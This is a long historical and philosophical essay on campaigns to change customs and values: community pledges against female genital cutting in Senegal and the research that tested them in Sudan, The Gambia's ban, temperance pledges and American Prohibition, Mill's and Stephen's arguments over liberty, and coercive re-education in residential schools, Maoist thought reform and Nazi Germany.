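Mackie ended the article by predicting that parents who had their daughters' genitals cut could also escape by pledging together, because they were in the same kind of trap. Genital cutting means removing or injuring a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It ranges from a prick to infibulation, in which the cutter removes most of the outer parts and closes the wound, leaving only a small opening. Cutting has no known health benefit and can cause bleeding, infection, infertility and death.

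As Kiderra reports in *It Takes a Village or 10*, Mackie sent the article to 25 international agencies and received no reply. In 1998 he read in a newspaper that some villagers in Senegal, who had never heard of him, had done what he predicted.

The villagers had taken a course run by Tostan, a Senegalese organisation. Mackie, in *Female Genital Cutting*, describes eighteen months of lessons in reading, health, problem-solving and managing money, in which teachers never told people what to do. In Malicounda Bambara, 39 women then took a further unit on women's health. When their teacher, whose own people do not practise cutting, raised the subject, they refused to take part and began speaking their own language. After several days they started to compare experiences. They found that many of them had the same problems, which each had blamed on other causes, and that cutting explained them.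 The village imam said that Islam did not require cutting and that he had spared his own daughters. The women persuaded the rest of the village, and on 31 July 1997 its roughly 3,000 people publicly gave up cutting.

Some neighbours sent hostile messages. The people of Keur Simbara, a smaller village, wanted to follow but said they first had to consult their relatives in ten other villages. Two men, one of them a 66-year-old imam, spent eight weeks visiting the villages, afraid at first that people would chase them out. In February 1998 delegates from thirteen villages with 8,000 inhabitants jointly declared an end to cutting. This is what one would expect of people worried about whom their children could marry.

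Of the reforms described so far, this one left the decision most fully with the people it affected. Women who had undergone cutting chose the aim, and they could have chosen another project or none. But villagers in Malicounda said they would identify and punish anyone who broke the commitment, so a family that disagreed had less freedom afterwards than before.

Eleven United Nations agencies endorsed Mackie's approach in 2009, and by Tostan's count more than 7,000 communities in eight countries have declared that they will give up cutting. But some families may go on cutting after their community's declaration. Good evidence on this was still scarce in 2016, when Vogt, Zaid and colleagues described their research, in *Changing Cultural Attitudes on Female Genital Cutting*, as one of very few studies able to show the effect of any programme against cutting.

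### The evidence from Sudan

Mackie's theory makes the testable prediction that, among families who marry one another, the share who cut will eventually settle near either zero or 100 per cent. If the threshold is 60 per cent, as in the foot-binding example, the share should rise towards 100 per cent in a community above it and fall towards zero in one below it.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira in 2013 (*Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*). Parents may lie about cutting to anyone who seems to come from the government or a charity, so the researchers looked for henna instead. Families in Gezira put henna on a young girl's feet only when they have her cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls entering primary school. During a routine examination, doctors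 asked each girl whether and when she had been "purified", the local word for cut.

In one of the 45 communities, every girl had been cut. In the other 44, some girls had been cut and others had not, and the rates did not fall into separate high and low groups. Families who cut often lived next door to families who did not.

A single community might contain two circles of families, one that cuts and one that does not, with families marrying only within their own circle. To check for this, the researchers also measured the attitudes of 2,260 adults with an implicit association test, which estimates how readily a person connects cut or uncut girls with good or bad words. Two circles with opposite norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the researchers found only one.

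A defender of Mackie could reply that Gezira was in the middle of a change, since his theory rules out only a stable mixture of families who cut and families who don't. That is possible after decades of campaigning, but all 44 communities would have had to be changing at once. The theory may still fit Malicounda, because evidence from one Sudanese state can't settle what happens in Senegal. Efferson and colleagues also don't claim that marriage is irrelevant, since some families in every community said they would refuse a match over cutting. But their data do rule out, at least for Gezira, the simple explanation that everyone is waiting for everyone else to stop.

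If some parents choose cutting because they think their religion demands it, they will carry on however many neighbours stop. Vogt told the University of Zurich that a public declaration against cutting may then only bring together families who were already inclined to give it up. A study of more than 5,000 adults in rural Ethiopia raises a similar doubt. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology reports that support for cutting there spread through everyday contact with relatives and other people, and that there was little community-wide backing.

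### Films about a family argument

If families already disagree, reformers can work with that disagreement instead of bringing in a view from outside. Vogt and colleagues made four versions of a 90-minute film about an extended family in rural Sudan, all with the same plot of love and deception. Three included about 27 minutes of argument over whether to cut the family's daughters. In one, the argument was about health, purity and religion, in another it was about marriage prospects, and in the third it covered all of these. WGBH's *What if Gilmore Girls had a female genital mutilation subplot* (2016) describes a scene in which women paint henna on one another's hands. One says that an uncut girl has trouble finding a husband, and her sister-in-law asks about the health risks. The films had no villains, but they were not neutral, since the grandfather finally gives his blessing to stopping.

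In the first experiment, people watched one of four versions of the film and took the implicit association test straight afterwards. Of those who saw the version without the argument, 36 per cent had positive associations with uncut girls, compared with 67 to 73 per cent in the other three groups. Average scores differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, a measure known as Cohen's d. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

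The second experiment covered 122 communities and tested people about a week after a single screening. Only the film that dealt with both subjects still had a detectable effect, of about 0.1. Most of that effect came from people who were already less negative about uncut girls, while those most opposed did not change. Neither experiment recorded whether anyone later had a daughter cut, so the films may have changed associations without changing any decisions. Vogt and colleagues suggest repeated exposure, such as a television series, which seems worth trying.

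### Outsiders and their own customs

Campaigns from abroad often cause resentment, and some anthropologists think the resentment is partly justified. Almost every society that ritually cuts girls also cuts boys, often at a similar age, yet Western campaigners usually don't oppose the boys' rite. Western reports tend to feature infibulation, which accounts for only about a tenth of cases worldwide. European and American clinics meanwhile sell operations on healthy labia. In parts of Africa, women run the girls' ceremony and gain standing and lasting friendships from it, so abolishing it may weaken women while men keep their own ceremony.

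Mackie finds cutting horrifying, but he makes some of these points himself. He writes that to parents who practise it, cutting is more like dentistry than violence. He also accepts that people have good reason to suspect outsiders who arrive worried about cutting but not about infant diarrhoea or vaccination.

The charge of inconsistency is fair, but one could resolve it either by tolerating the cutting of girls or by no longer tolerating the cutting of boys. Consent gives some guidance, since adults who buy cosmetic surgery have chosen it, while six-year-old girls and baby boys have not chosen to be cut. Objections to cutting girls also come from within the countries where it is practised. In allAfrica's *Gambian Women Tell of Lifelong Pain After FGM* (2026), 23-year-old Njemmeh Jallow describes a procedure she was too young to understand, whose effects she says have continued into her marriage.

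### The Gambia's ban

Laws against cutting have a mixed record. Colonial bans in Sudan and Kenya provoked political resistance, and the Kenyan nationalist Jomo Kenyatta used the British ban to unite his people, the Kikuyu. Senegal passed a law in January 1999, after delegates from the villages that had made declarations took part in the parliamentary debate. Mackie thought the law provoked defiance but also gave local opponents of cutting another argument. He warns that a ban can drive the practice underground, where it becomes less safe. A ban can also make its effect hard to measure, because parents who fear prosecution may lie in surveys, and part of any drop in reported cutting may be concealment.

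The Gambia, Senegal's neighbour, banned cutting in 2015. Almost three-quarters of Gambian women aged 15 to 49 have undergone it, and nearly two-thirds of those were cut before they were five, according to StopVAW's *Religious Leaders' Attempts to Overturn FGM heard by the Supreme Court*. Offenders face up to three years in prison, but nobody enforced the law for most of a decade. *Navigating the politics of backlash* (Somji, 2025) describes how the first convictions, in 2023, set off a campaign that nearly overturned the ban.

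In March 2024, 42 members of The Gambia's National Assembly voted to advance a bill to repeal the ban on female genital mutilation. The campaigner Isatou Touray recalls in *Inside the campaign that stopped The Gambia reversing its FGM ban* (2026) that women's groups organised for months, and that in July the Assembly rejected the bill by 34 votes to 19. The bill was a backlash against enforcement of the ban, which had provoked nothing like it while it was largely unenforced. CMI's *Women's activism in the context of religious counter-mobilisation* concludes that legislation from above is not enough where religious and traditional leaders also influence whether people obey.

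The ban survived, but it did not stop the practice. In August 2025 a one-month-old girl bled to death after being cut, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). By then opponents of the ban were turning to the courts, and they now argue in the Supreme Court that it violates their constitutional rights to culture and religion. The Point's *Gender Analysis* (2026) reports that five judges heard medical and government witnesses in July 2026, and the case was still undecided in early August.

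The judges could uphold the law or strike it down. Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity's *Law, culture and social change* raises the possibility that they might instead narrow it to allow cutting by medical staff. Kiderra notes that some parents elsewhere already turn to a doctor or nurse for the cutting when campaigners tell them only that the traditional method is unsafe.

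## Drink, from voluntary pledges to Prohibition

On 2 April 1840, six friends drinking in a Baltimore tavern sent four of the group, half as a joke, to hear a visiting temperance lecturer. Three days later, all six decided to give up alcohol. William Mitchell, a tailor, wrote a pledge against spirits, beer, wine and cider, and took it to a blacksmith the next morning. The blacksmith, still in bed and ill from Sunday's drinking, got up and signed first. They called themselves the Washington Temperance Society. Maxwell (1950) reports in *The Washingtonian Movement* that about a thousand reformed drunkards marched in the society's first anniversary parade.

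A man can benefit from sobriety whatever his neighbours do, whereas a family that was alone in giving up foot-binding put its daughter's marriage at risk. The man's main obstacle is his own desire to drink. For about a century, American reformers tried to change that desire, or at least to stop people from satisfying it, first with pledges and eventually with a constitutional amendment.

### The pledge movements

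Early Americans considered spirits a food and a medicine, and farm workers received them as part of their pay. Whiskey was also the cheapest way to move grain, since a packhorse could carry four bushels of grain or the whiskey made from twenty-four. The most conservative estimate in Aaron and Musto (1981, in *Alcohol and Public Policy*) is that consumption of spirits doubled between 1792 and 1810, to almost 5 gallons a person each year.

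The American Temperance Society, founded in 1826, at first asked people to give up spirits but not wine or beer. According to a catalogue note from Iowa City Public Library, the society claimed more than two million pledges by 1835, and alcohol consumption fell from seven gallons a person in 1830 to slightly more than three in 1840. In 1836 the society's successor demanded total abstinence, and about 2,000 local societies refused.

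These societies had little hope for drunkards. Justin Edwards, one of the founders, had written in 1822 that reformers should look after the temperate, since "the drunkards will soon die, and the land be free". The Washingtonians instead started with the drunkards. At their meetings, members described their own drinking and how they had stopped, and each man was supposed to bring another. The Boston society picked men up in the street, lodged them in boarding houses, fed their families and helped them find work.

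This approach may have influenced drinkers' desires indirectly. John Hawkins, a hatter who became the movement's best speaker, had a religious conversion at 18 but still craved alcohol. By June 1840 he was drinking more than a quart a day. He signed the pledge after some of his old drinking companions did, and they encouraged him afterwards. A man in Hawkins's position already wished he did not want to drink, so the society was helping him make a change he had chosen. It also gave him new company, which probably mattered as much as signing the pledge.

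It is hard to tell how many people stopped drinking. The American Temperance Union claimed that five million people had signed a pledge by 1843, but Maxwell notes that spirits consumption among people aged 15 and over fell by only 14.3 per cent between 1840 and 1850. Many of the signers were probably children. Of 42,273 pledged members in 82 Vermont towns, only 518 were reformed drunkards. If the estimates for the 1830s are roughly right, drinking fell most before the Washingtonians existed, when the usual pledge still allowed wine and beer.

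In Ireland, the friar Theobald Mathew began leading a total-abstinence campaign from Cork in 1838. Beckingham, of the University of Nottingham, writes that perhaps six million people had taken the pledge by 1843, though estimates vary. That would have been most of the population, including children. The tax records are more reliable. According to Library Ireland's *Father Theobald Mathew*, spirits consumption fell from 12.3 million gallons in 1839 to 6.5 million in 1842. The duty also rose, from 2s. 4d. to 2s. 8d. a gallon (revenue divided by gallons), so higher prices may explain part of the fall, and some drinkers may have switched to illegal whiskey. But a tax rise of fourpence a gallon is unlikely to explain a drop of almost half.

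The campaign's gains did not last long. O'Connor (2020), in *Alcohol in the DIB*, blames loose organisation and a shortage of alternatives to pastimes that involved drinking. Mathew could not keep returning to the places where he had preached, and some people had believed that a pledge taken from him carried special power. The famine then struck hardest in the counties where the movement had been strongest. Alcohol consumption grew even as the population fell. The Irish Times' *An Irishman's Diary* suggests that Mathew's more lasting, unintended effect was to help move Irish tastes from spirits to beer.

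### The Maine law

Relapse and their theory of addiction both gave reformers a reason to turn to the law. According to *From Prohibition to Regulation*, temperance supporters believed that moderate drinking naturally led to compulsive drinking. On this view, taverns would keep producing new drunkards no matter how many existing ones signed the pledge.

In 1851 Maine banned alcohol except as medicine. Within four years, according to Annenberg Classroom, thirteen of the thirty-one states had passed temperance laws. The movement then lost ground. In 1855 Neal Dow, the mayor of Portland and the main promoter of the Maine law, violently suppressed a protest against it. Elsewhere, legislatures repealed their laws or courts struck them down. American Heritage reports that only Maine, Vermont and Connecticut still had prohibition by the Civil War.

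National consumption rose from 2.05 gallons of pure alcohol per person in 1850 to 2.53 in 1860, according to Ohio State University's *U.S. Consumption of Beverage Alcohol*. This average includes states that never passed a ban, so it doesn't measure the laws' effect where officials enforced them.

### Mill and his critics

John Stuart Mill attacked the Maine law and its British admirers in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle holds that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for that person's own physical or moral good. Mill applied the principle to the pressure of public opinion as well as to law. He excluded children and peoples he considered backward from its protection, and the second exclusion let him defend colonial rule.

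Prohibitionists said they were only banning a trade. Mill replied that the buyer loses as much liberty when the state makes wine unobtainable as when it forbids him to drink it. The secretary of the United Kingdom Alliance, which wanted a British Maine law, had argued that the drink trade violated his "social rights" because it created disorder, taxed him to support the poverty it caused, and surrounded him with moral dangers. Mill thought this amounted to claiming a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought, which could justify any interference.

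The objection works well against the complaint about moral dangers, but less well against those about violence and the cost of poor relief, which are harms to others in the ordinary sense. Mill's answer was to punish the harm itself. He would restrict the drinking of a man already convicted of violence while drunk, and punish a man who neglected his family, whether he had spent his money on gin or anything else. A prohibitionist could fairly reply that this helps a wife only after her husband has hit her.

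Mill thought people may reason with a drinker, plead with him or avoid his company, as long as they do not set out to punish him. Mill also wanted what he called "experiments of living". He thought that nobody yet knows all the good ways to live, so people should be free to try different ones and let others see the results. A temperance society and a household that serves wine with dinner are both such experiments, and a national ban would stop people from comparing them.

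The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen replied in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) that Mill had set the wrong limit on compulsion. He argued that most people behave decently partly because they fear punishment or contempt, so every society already presses its morality on its members. Stephen thought society could be right to do this, and that criminal law was right to punish gross vice because it is vice. In his view, compulsion was wrong only if its aim was bad, if it would not work, or if its harms outweighed its benefits.

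Stephen's second and third conditions are stricter than they look. He warned that a law far ahead of common opinion produces hypocrisy and a furious reaction, and wrote that "to be able to punish, a moral majority must be overwhelming". By his standards, the case for banning drink depended on how many people really condemned it. But he offered little protection against a large majority that was wrong.

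In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that power distorts moral judgement. People who benefit from an arrangement easily mistake their interests for what is right, and argument alone seldom corrects them, because they also decide whose arguments count. Petitions, boycotts, testimony and revolts by enslaved people made it harder for the British to ignore the people slavery harmed. A change in moral opinion deserves more trust when it comes through such a challenge. Emancipation then tested the planters' predictions about how free people would behave, which made it an experiment in Mill's sense.

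Anderson's argument makes a better case for temperance than Mill's does. The women who organised a temperance crusade in Ohio in the 1870s could not vote, and many wives had little legal protection from drunken husbands. But the people police would arrest under a ban also needed a chance to contest it, and some had almost no chance to do so.

### How much Americans drank under Prohibition

After 1905 the Anti-Saloon League led the campaign for prohibition, mostly by threatening to turn close elections against politicians who opposed it. García-Jimeno's *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (2011) estimates that the share of counties under some form of prohibition rose from at most 15 per cent in 1900 to almost 80 per cent just before the Eighteenth Amendment. The amendment, which took effect in January 1920, banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating drinks. It also gave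 Congress and the states shared power to enforce the ban, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 3* (2023) explains.

Nobody kept sales records for illegal drink, so Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* estimates consumption from its effects, using statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. It takes the relationship between these statistics and consumption in years when sales were legal, and applies it to the dry years.

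Suppose a city made 18 drunkenness arrests per thousand people when the average adult drank 2.4 gallons of alcohol a year, and 9 when the average was 1.2. Six arrests per thousand in 1921 would then suggest an average of 0.8 gallons. But if the police had become twice as ready to arrest drunks, the same rate would suggest only 0.4. Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease common among heavy drinkers, do not depend on the police, but they can take years to rise after people start drinking more. Using several measures reduces the risk of being misled by any one of them.

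Miron and Zwiebel conclude that alcohol consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then recovered within several years to 60 or 70 per cent. Consumption barely changed immediately after repeal.

The law may not have caused all of the early fall. In the 255 cities for which García-Jimeno has complete figures, drunkenness arrests dropped from about 18 to 7 per thousand people before national Prohibition began, and started rising again in 1920. Arrests fell as states introduced their own bans. Yet *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that state bans had minimal effect on cirrhosis deaths. Arrests may have fallen because closing the saloons moved drunkenness indoors, where the police did not see it.

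Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, goes further and concludes that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Miron suggests that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive. Another possible explanation is that it did not raise prices much. But the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes prohibition, reports that prices rose unevenly, by more than 700 per cent for beer and 270 per cent for spirits, because smugglers could hide whiskey more easily. The ban thus pushed drinkers towards spirits, the opposite of what happened in Ireland.

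### Deaths, crime and unequal enforcement

Prohibitionists had expected crime to fall, but García-Jimeno (2016), the published version of the earlier study, attributes a 15 per cent increase in the homicide rate to enforcement of the ban. This figure depends on a model. A simpler comparison in the 2011 draft finds a peak of 3.1 extra killings a year per 100,000 people, but the margin of error is so wide that the true figure could be zero.

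After repeal in 1933, some places stayed dry longer than others. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) uses these differences to compare cities. Ending the local ban was associated with a 14.7 per cent fall in homicide and a 10.1 per cent fall in deaths from accidents other than car crashes. These accidents include poisonings, which had been common because bootleggers sold contaminated alcohol. The homicide figure is similar to the older estimate, which used a different method and different years, so a real effect is fairly likely.

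Enforcement depended on where people lived and who they were. Congress paid for only a small federal force, so local police and courts had to do most of the work. García-Jimeno describes weak enforcement in the big northern cities, while southern authorities enforced the law particularly against Black people. Many white southern politicians had supported Prohibition partly to control them. Courts had so many cases that they held "bargain days", when defendants pleaded guilty in return for a small fine. The law also let people keep drink at home for themselves and their guests, so anyone rich enough to fill a cellar in 1919 could go on drinking legally.

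### How opinion turned

In García-Jimeno's model, support for a ban depends on voters' moral views about drinking, which are assumed to be fixed, and their beliefs about what the ban will do to crime. Each year a city's voters choose how strictly to enforce the law. Enforcement and the size of the illegal market affect the number of killings, and voters use the homicide rate to revise their beliefs before they choose again.

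An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can change someone's mind. Suppose a voter who disapproves of drink is 95 per cent sure that the ban does not cause crime. The chance of a bad year for killings is 10 per cent if she is right and 50 per cent if she is wrong. By the rules of probability, one bad year should reduce her confidence to 79 per cent, a second to 43 and a third to 13. She may then want repeal even though she disapproves of drink as much as ever. In a city that barely enforces the ban, a bad year is much weaker evidence of the ban's effects. The model therefore predicts that more sceptical voters would have enforced the law less and suffered less crime, but would also have changed their minds more slowly.

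García-Jimeno estimates that people, including many who disliked the ban, were very optimistic about it at first. Between referendums held before Prohibition and those held after it, the vote against the ban rose by about 10 percentage points in the South, 20 in the West and Midwest, and 30 in the Northeast. The model fits these shifts much less well if voters cannot learn. But the model treats moral views as fixed, so it cannot show whether they changed. Novels and films made drinking look glamorous in the same years, and may have changed some people's views of drinking itself.

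The historian J. S. Blocker gives the economy a larger role in repeal. In Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, which reprints a 2006 article, Blocker points out that Americans elected Herbert Hoover, a supporter of Prohibition, in 1928, when the crime and the speakeasies were already familiar. Repeal came in 1933, four years into the Depression, when supporters of repeal could promise jobs and tax revenue. But Montana, Nevada and Wisconsin had dropped their own enforcement laws before the crash of 1929. New York had done so in 1923, though its cities had opposed the ban from the start. Disillusion had probably weakened the law in much of the country by 1929, and the Depression then led to its repeal.

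### The five questions, for the pledge and the law

In Baltimore, the people who chose the goal were the ones who had to give up drinking. Prohibition had large majorities in Congress and the state legislatures, but many voters did not know which drinks it would ban. Congress defined them in the Volstead Act, which it wrote only after the states had ratified the amendment. The act set the limit at 0.5 per cent alcohol, which stunned brewers who had expected beer of moderate strength to stay legal.

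The pledge movements relied on personal stories, practical help and the excitement of a crowd. More than a hundred people signed during one New York meeting, some in tears and at least one drunk. These were hardly calm decisions, though signers could reconsider the next day. The campaign for the law was more troubling in its use of schools. By 1901 every state required temperance lessons, and half of all school districts had to use a textbook that described alcohol as always an addictive poison. Many teachers thought the lessons unscientific. Children who were taught only this view had little chance to compare it with others.

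Mathew's pledge bound people only "as long as I continue a member" of the society, so in principle they could leave. Some nevertheless believed it was a lifelong vow and that God would punish them for breaking it, and critics accused the movement of giving the pledge to children. Nobody could opt out of Prohibition, but voters could reject it, and they did in 1933. Southern states, however, kept most of their Black residents from voting.

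Not all of the law's supporters had given up drinking. The Washingtonians had at least asked signers to give up drink, but the Anti-Saloon League did not require its members to abstain. Blocker thinks that many people who voted dry went on drinking. They wanted to close the saloons where other people drank.

The pledges and Prohibition had different lasting effects. Many pledgers relapsed within a few years, although the Boston society was still holding weekly meetings in 1860. After repeal, consumption was 1.2 gallons of alcohol a person, less than half its level before Prohibition. In 1939, 42 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they never drank. By Blocker's figures, consumption did not pass its old peak until the early 1970s. Blocker concludes that Prohibition taught part of a generation to live without alcohol.

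That may be true, but the Depression left people with less to spend on drink, and no comparable poll from before 1920 shows how many abstained then. Miron and Zwiebel also estimate that consumption returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level within about a decade of repeal. Their disagreement with Blocker may come partly from the choice of baseline years, since Blocker compares later drinking with an unusually high peak. Even by Blocker's account, most Americans were drinking again or had never stopped, and about two-fifths of Americans still told pollsters in the late 1930s that they wanted national Prohibition.

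## States that tried to remake people, 1870s to 1970s

In 1879 Richard Henry Pratt, a US army officer, opened a boarding school for Native American children in an old barracks at Carlisle, Pennsylvania. He later summed up its purpose as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man". He wanted to take away the children's languages, religions and ties to their own people, whereas Prohibition targeted only drinking. The children also had no vote, so they couldn't reverse the policy as voters eventually reversed Prohibition.

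Over the next hundred years, governments in Canada, China and Germany also tried to change what whole groups of people valued. Some of these attempts largely failed, while others changed people's beliefs for life, which made those attempts worse.

### Boarding schools for Indigenous children

Canada's government paid for residential schools that churches mostly ran, and the last one did not close until the 1990s. The schools were meant to do far more than teach. PressProgress' *5 shameful truths we now know about Canada's residential school history* quotes the opening of the final report by Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which lists eliminating Aboriginal governments and ending the treaties among the "central goals" of national policy. If children grew up without their parents' language and beliefs, Canada would eventually have no separate peoples to hold treaties with.

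The main method was to separate children from their families. *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future*, by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, says officials took children "forcibly if necessary". The schools kept them for much of their childhood. Staff often punished pupils for speaking their own languages, and many children suffered physical and sexual abuse.

About 150,000 First Nations, Métis and Inuit children attended Canada's residential schools (Mas, *By the numbers*, CBC News). The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada documented 3,200 deaths. Its chair, the judge Murray Sinclair, believed as many as 6,000 children might have died, because the government had stopped recording deaths (Babych, 2015, *New details about missing children in TRC final report*). These figures imply that between one pupil in 47 and one in 25 died. The commission concluded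 that no other school system would have tolerated such numbers. According to The Tyee (2025), officials knew the schools were substandard and repeatedly ignored the consequences. The count of 3,200 does not depend on ground surveys, though some people who deny the deaths point to uncertainty about whether those surveys have found unmarked graves.

The United States finished its own inquiry in 2024. *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report, Volume II* (Newland, 2024) lists 417 federal schools in 37 states or territories and confirms that at least 973 children died. Another 1,025 institutions had similar aims but did not meet the inquiry's criteria. Investigators identified 18,624 children by name, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Federal Investigation Finds At Least 973 Children Died*. Both counts are incomplete, so dividing the deaths by the names would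 not give a meaningful death rate. The government acknowledges that more children died, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *At least 31 Alaska Native children died in federal boarding schools* (2024).

Bryan Newland, the official who led the inquiry, said the policies had undeniably failed, and spoke of strengthening "what they could not destroy" (U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Haaland Announces Major Milestones for Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative*). Native peoples still exist, so the policies failed in their largest aim, but that did little to help the individual children. In Canada, former pupils made 37,951 claims for injuries from abuse, about one for every four children who ever attended, even though many had died before they could claim.

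### Thought reform in China

Orthodox Marxists expected revolutionary attitudes to come from factory workers. Mao Zedong's Chinese Communist Party had few factory workers and needed peasants and captured enemy soldiers, so its leaders decided that anyone could learn these attitudes. In *Brainwashing* (1960), the social psychologist Edgar Schein traces the party's later methods to this need for converts.

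After the party took power in 1949, it organised study groups of ten to twelve people in villages, schools, factories and jails. Members wrote their life stories and searched them for reactionary tendencies. They had a duty to raise any doubts about the official view, but everyone else then had to defend that view until the group agreed. The lessons mixed politics with ordinary morality, teaching, for example, that being unselfish meant being willing to pay ever higher taxes. Students training for party posts might publicly denounce their fathers to show that they had broken with the past.

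The most intensive version took place in prisons, especially in Peking. A new prisoner was told he was guilty but not of what, because his first task was to discover his crime. Schein divides what followed into two phases.

In the first phase, "unfreezing", the prison broke down whatever held the prisoner's old beliefs in place. He slept little, ate badly and received no letters. His cellmates, who were further along in their own reform, reviled him day and night for refusing to confess. If he was manacled, he also depended on his cellmates to feed him.

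In the second phase, "changing", he began to see that his cellmates sincerely meant to reform themselves and help him. As he grew closer to them, he learned to judge himself from what they called the people's standpoint. He had to see his real actions as criminal, though he did not have to invent crimes. For instance, an innocent letter about a trip through farmland might have given the American enemy useful economic information. Once he began to confess, the abuse gave way to warmth. Whether the change lasted depended on how well it fitted his other values and whether people at home supported it.

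The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied fifteen Chinese citizens and twenty-five Westerners who had been through thought reform. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he proposed eight features for judging any environment suspected of brainwashing. Most of the examples below come from Schein's account.

1. Milieu control: the organisers control what people read, hear and tell one another. Prisoners could get no non-Communist newspapers.
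2. Mystical manipulation: the organisers plan events that look spontaneous. Citizens "volunteered" enthusiastically for things they had to do.
3. The demand for purity: everything is either good or bad, and people must strive for perfection. A prisoner who took up too much room while asleep was showing bourgeois selfishness.
4. The cult of confession: people must keep exposing their faults to the group. A prisoner might rewrite his confession half a dozen times.
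5. The sacred science: the doctrine counts as both holy and scientifically certain, so a discussion can have only one outcome.
6. Loading the language: stock phrases take the place of thought. Prisoners in chains heard that they were enjoying the "lenient policy".
7. Doctrine over person: if the doctrine conflicts with someone's experience, the experience has to give way. A missionary who remembered trying to help people had to accept that he was a criminal.
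8. The dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist. Prisoners faced threats of death, or of never going home.

Any one of these features can occur in a harmless place. Monks confess, for example, and political parties repeat stock phrases. The list is more useful when many features occur together and people cannot leave.

### How long the changes lasted

Thought reform converted few of the Westerners who went through it. Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 experienced the full prison method, and that even they rarely came out professing Communist beliefs. Of those who did, several later wondered how they could ever have believed such things, and several wavered between the two sides. Others still believed they had been guilty, and some were grateful. Their gratitude, like other endorsement after the fact, does little to justify the prison.

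China also held several thousand United Nations soldiers during the Korean War. More than 40 per cent of the prisoners died in their first six months of captivity, and their captors offered better food and medicine to men who cooperated. Many signed peace petitions or made broadcasts, but there was almost no ideological conversion, and only 21 Americans refused to go home. The lectures did not help persuade them. One lecturer claimed that very few Americans owned a car, which the prisoners knew was false. Schein (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, concluded from interviews with released prisoners that the feared "brainwashing" was intensive indoctrination.

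This evidence comes mainly from foreigners who went home to families and friends with different views, so it is a weaker guide to the Chinese, who stayed. The evidence about the Chinese is mixed. Visitors noticed how similarly everyone spoke and acted, and many serious young people seemed inspired. But when Mao invited criticism in the Hundred Flowers campaign, he got a great deal of it, and defectors reported that people took part in their study groups without conviction.

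### What Nazi schooling left behind

Nazi Germany started with children. Teachers brought race into the whole curriculum, and young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) examined whether the effects were still visible half a century later.

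The study used national surveys from 1996 and 2006. The 5,300 respondents lived in 264 towns and cities and had German parents and grandparents. They answered seven questions about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7, including whether Jews had too much influence in the world, shared the blame for their own persecution, and exploited their status as victims. Voigtländer and Voth counted respondents as committed antisemites if they scored 6 or 7 on all of these three questions.

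About 4 per cent of the whole sample met this definition, but about 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s did. That was more than twice the share among people born in the decade before or the decade after. The gap remained after adjusting for education and other personal characteristics. Old age can't explain it, since people born earlier were less likely to be committed antisemites. Women born in the 1920s, who had also grown up under the Nazis, showed a similar excess of extreme views, but men born in that decade did not. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war.

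Indoctrination worked best where it agreed with what people already thought. Let v be the average percentage of the vote that antisemitic parties won in a district between 1890 and 1912. In one of the study's models, being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed antisemite by about

4.3 + 0.4v percentage points.

The increase was about 4 points where those parties had won nothing and about 8 where they had won 10 per cent. Local prejudice therefore roughly doubled the effect, which was present even without it.

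It is harder to say which part of the Nazi programme was responsible. The effect was no larger in towns with more radios, cinema seats or party members, so Voigtländer and Voth attribute it to schools and youth groups. They inferred this by elimination and could not compare towns with and without Nazi schools, because every town had them. The children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat, and in the more prejudiced districts they probably heard the same ideas at home. Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth leader, wrote that his generation "never had a chance unless our parents were brave enough to resist".

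Around nine in ten people in this group were not committed antisemites when surveyed. Even so, Nazi schooling probably had more lasting success than the Peking prison, with much less pressure on each person. Judged only by how long its effects lasted, it would be one of the more successful reforms in this history.

### Re-educating occupied Germany

The American army arrived in 1945 intending to undo this work. Germans who held or wanted responsible jobs had to fill in a 131-item questionnaire about their careers, memberships and past. Cinemas in the American zone showed *Death Mills*, a short film about the concentration camps. The Americans removed Nazi textbooks and many teachers from schools. They also pressed for common schools to replace the system that separated children into different schools at an early age, but Bavaria in particular resisted this change.

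*Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) describes how denazification, the removal of Nazis from public life, grew. Officials searched the records of some 13 million people and handled about 3.5 million cases. By the start of 1947 they had removed 292,089 people from public or important private posts and barred another 81,673.

The army also surveyed Germans regularly, which left an unusually good record of their opinions. In December 1945, 84 per cent said the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders had taught them something new, most often about the concentration camps. Learning the facts did not make most people reject Nazism altogether. In November 1945, 53 per cent called it a good idea badly carried out. That share fell to 42 per cent in July 1946 but rose to 55 per cent by August 1947, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes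 toward National Socialism (1945–47)*. Among people under 30, it was 68 per cent. In December 1946, the army's researchers classified 39 per cent of respondents as antisemites, and nearly half of those as intense antisemites.

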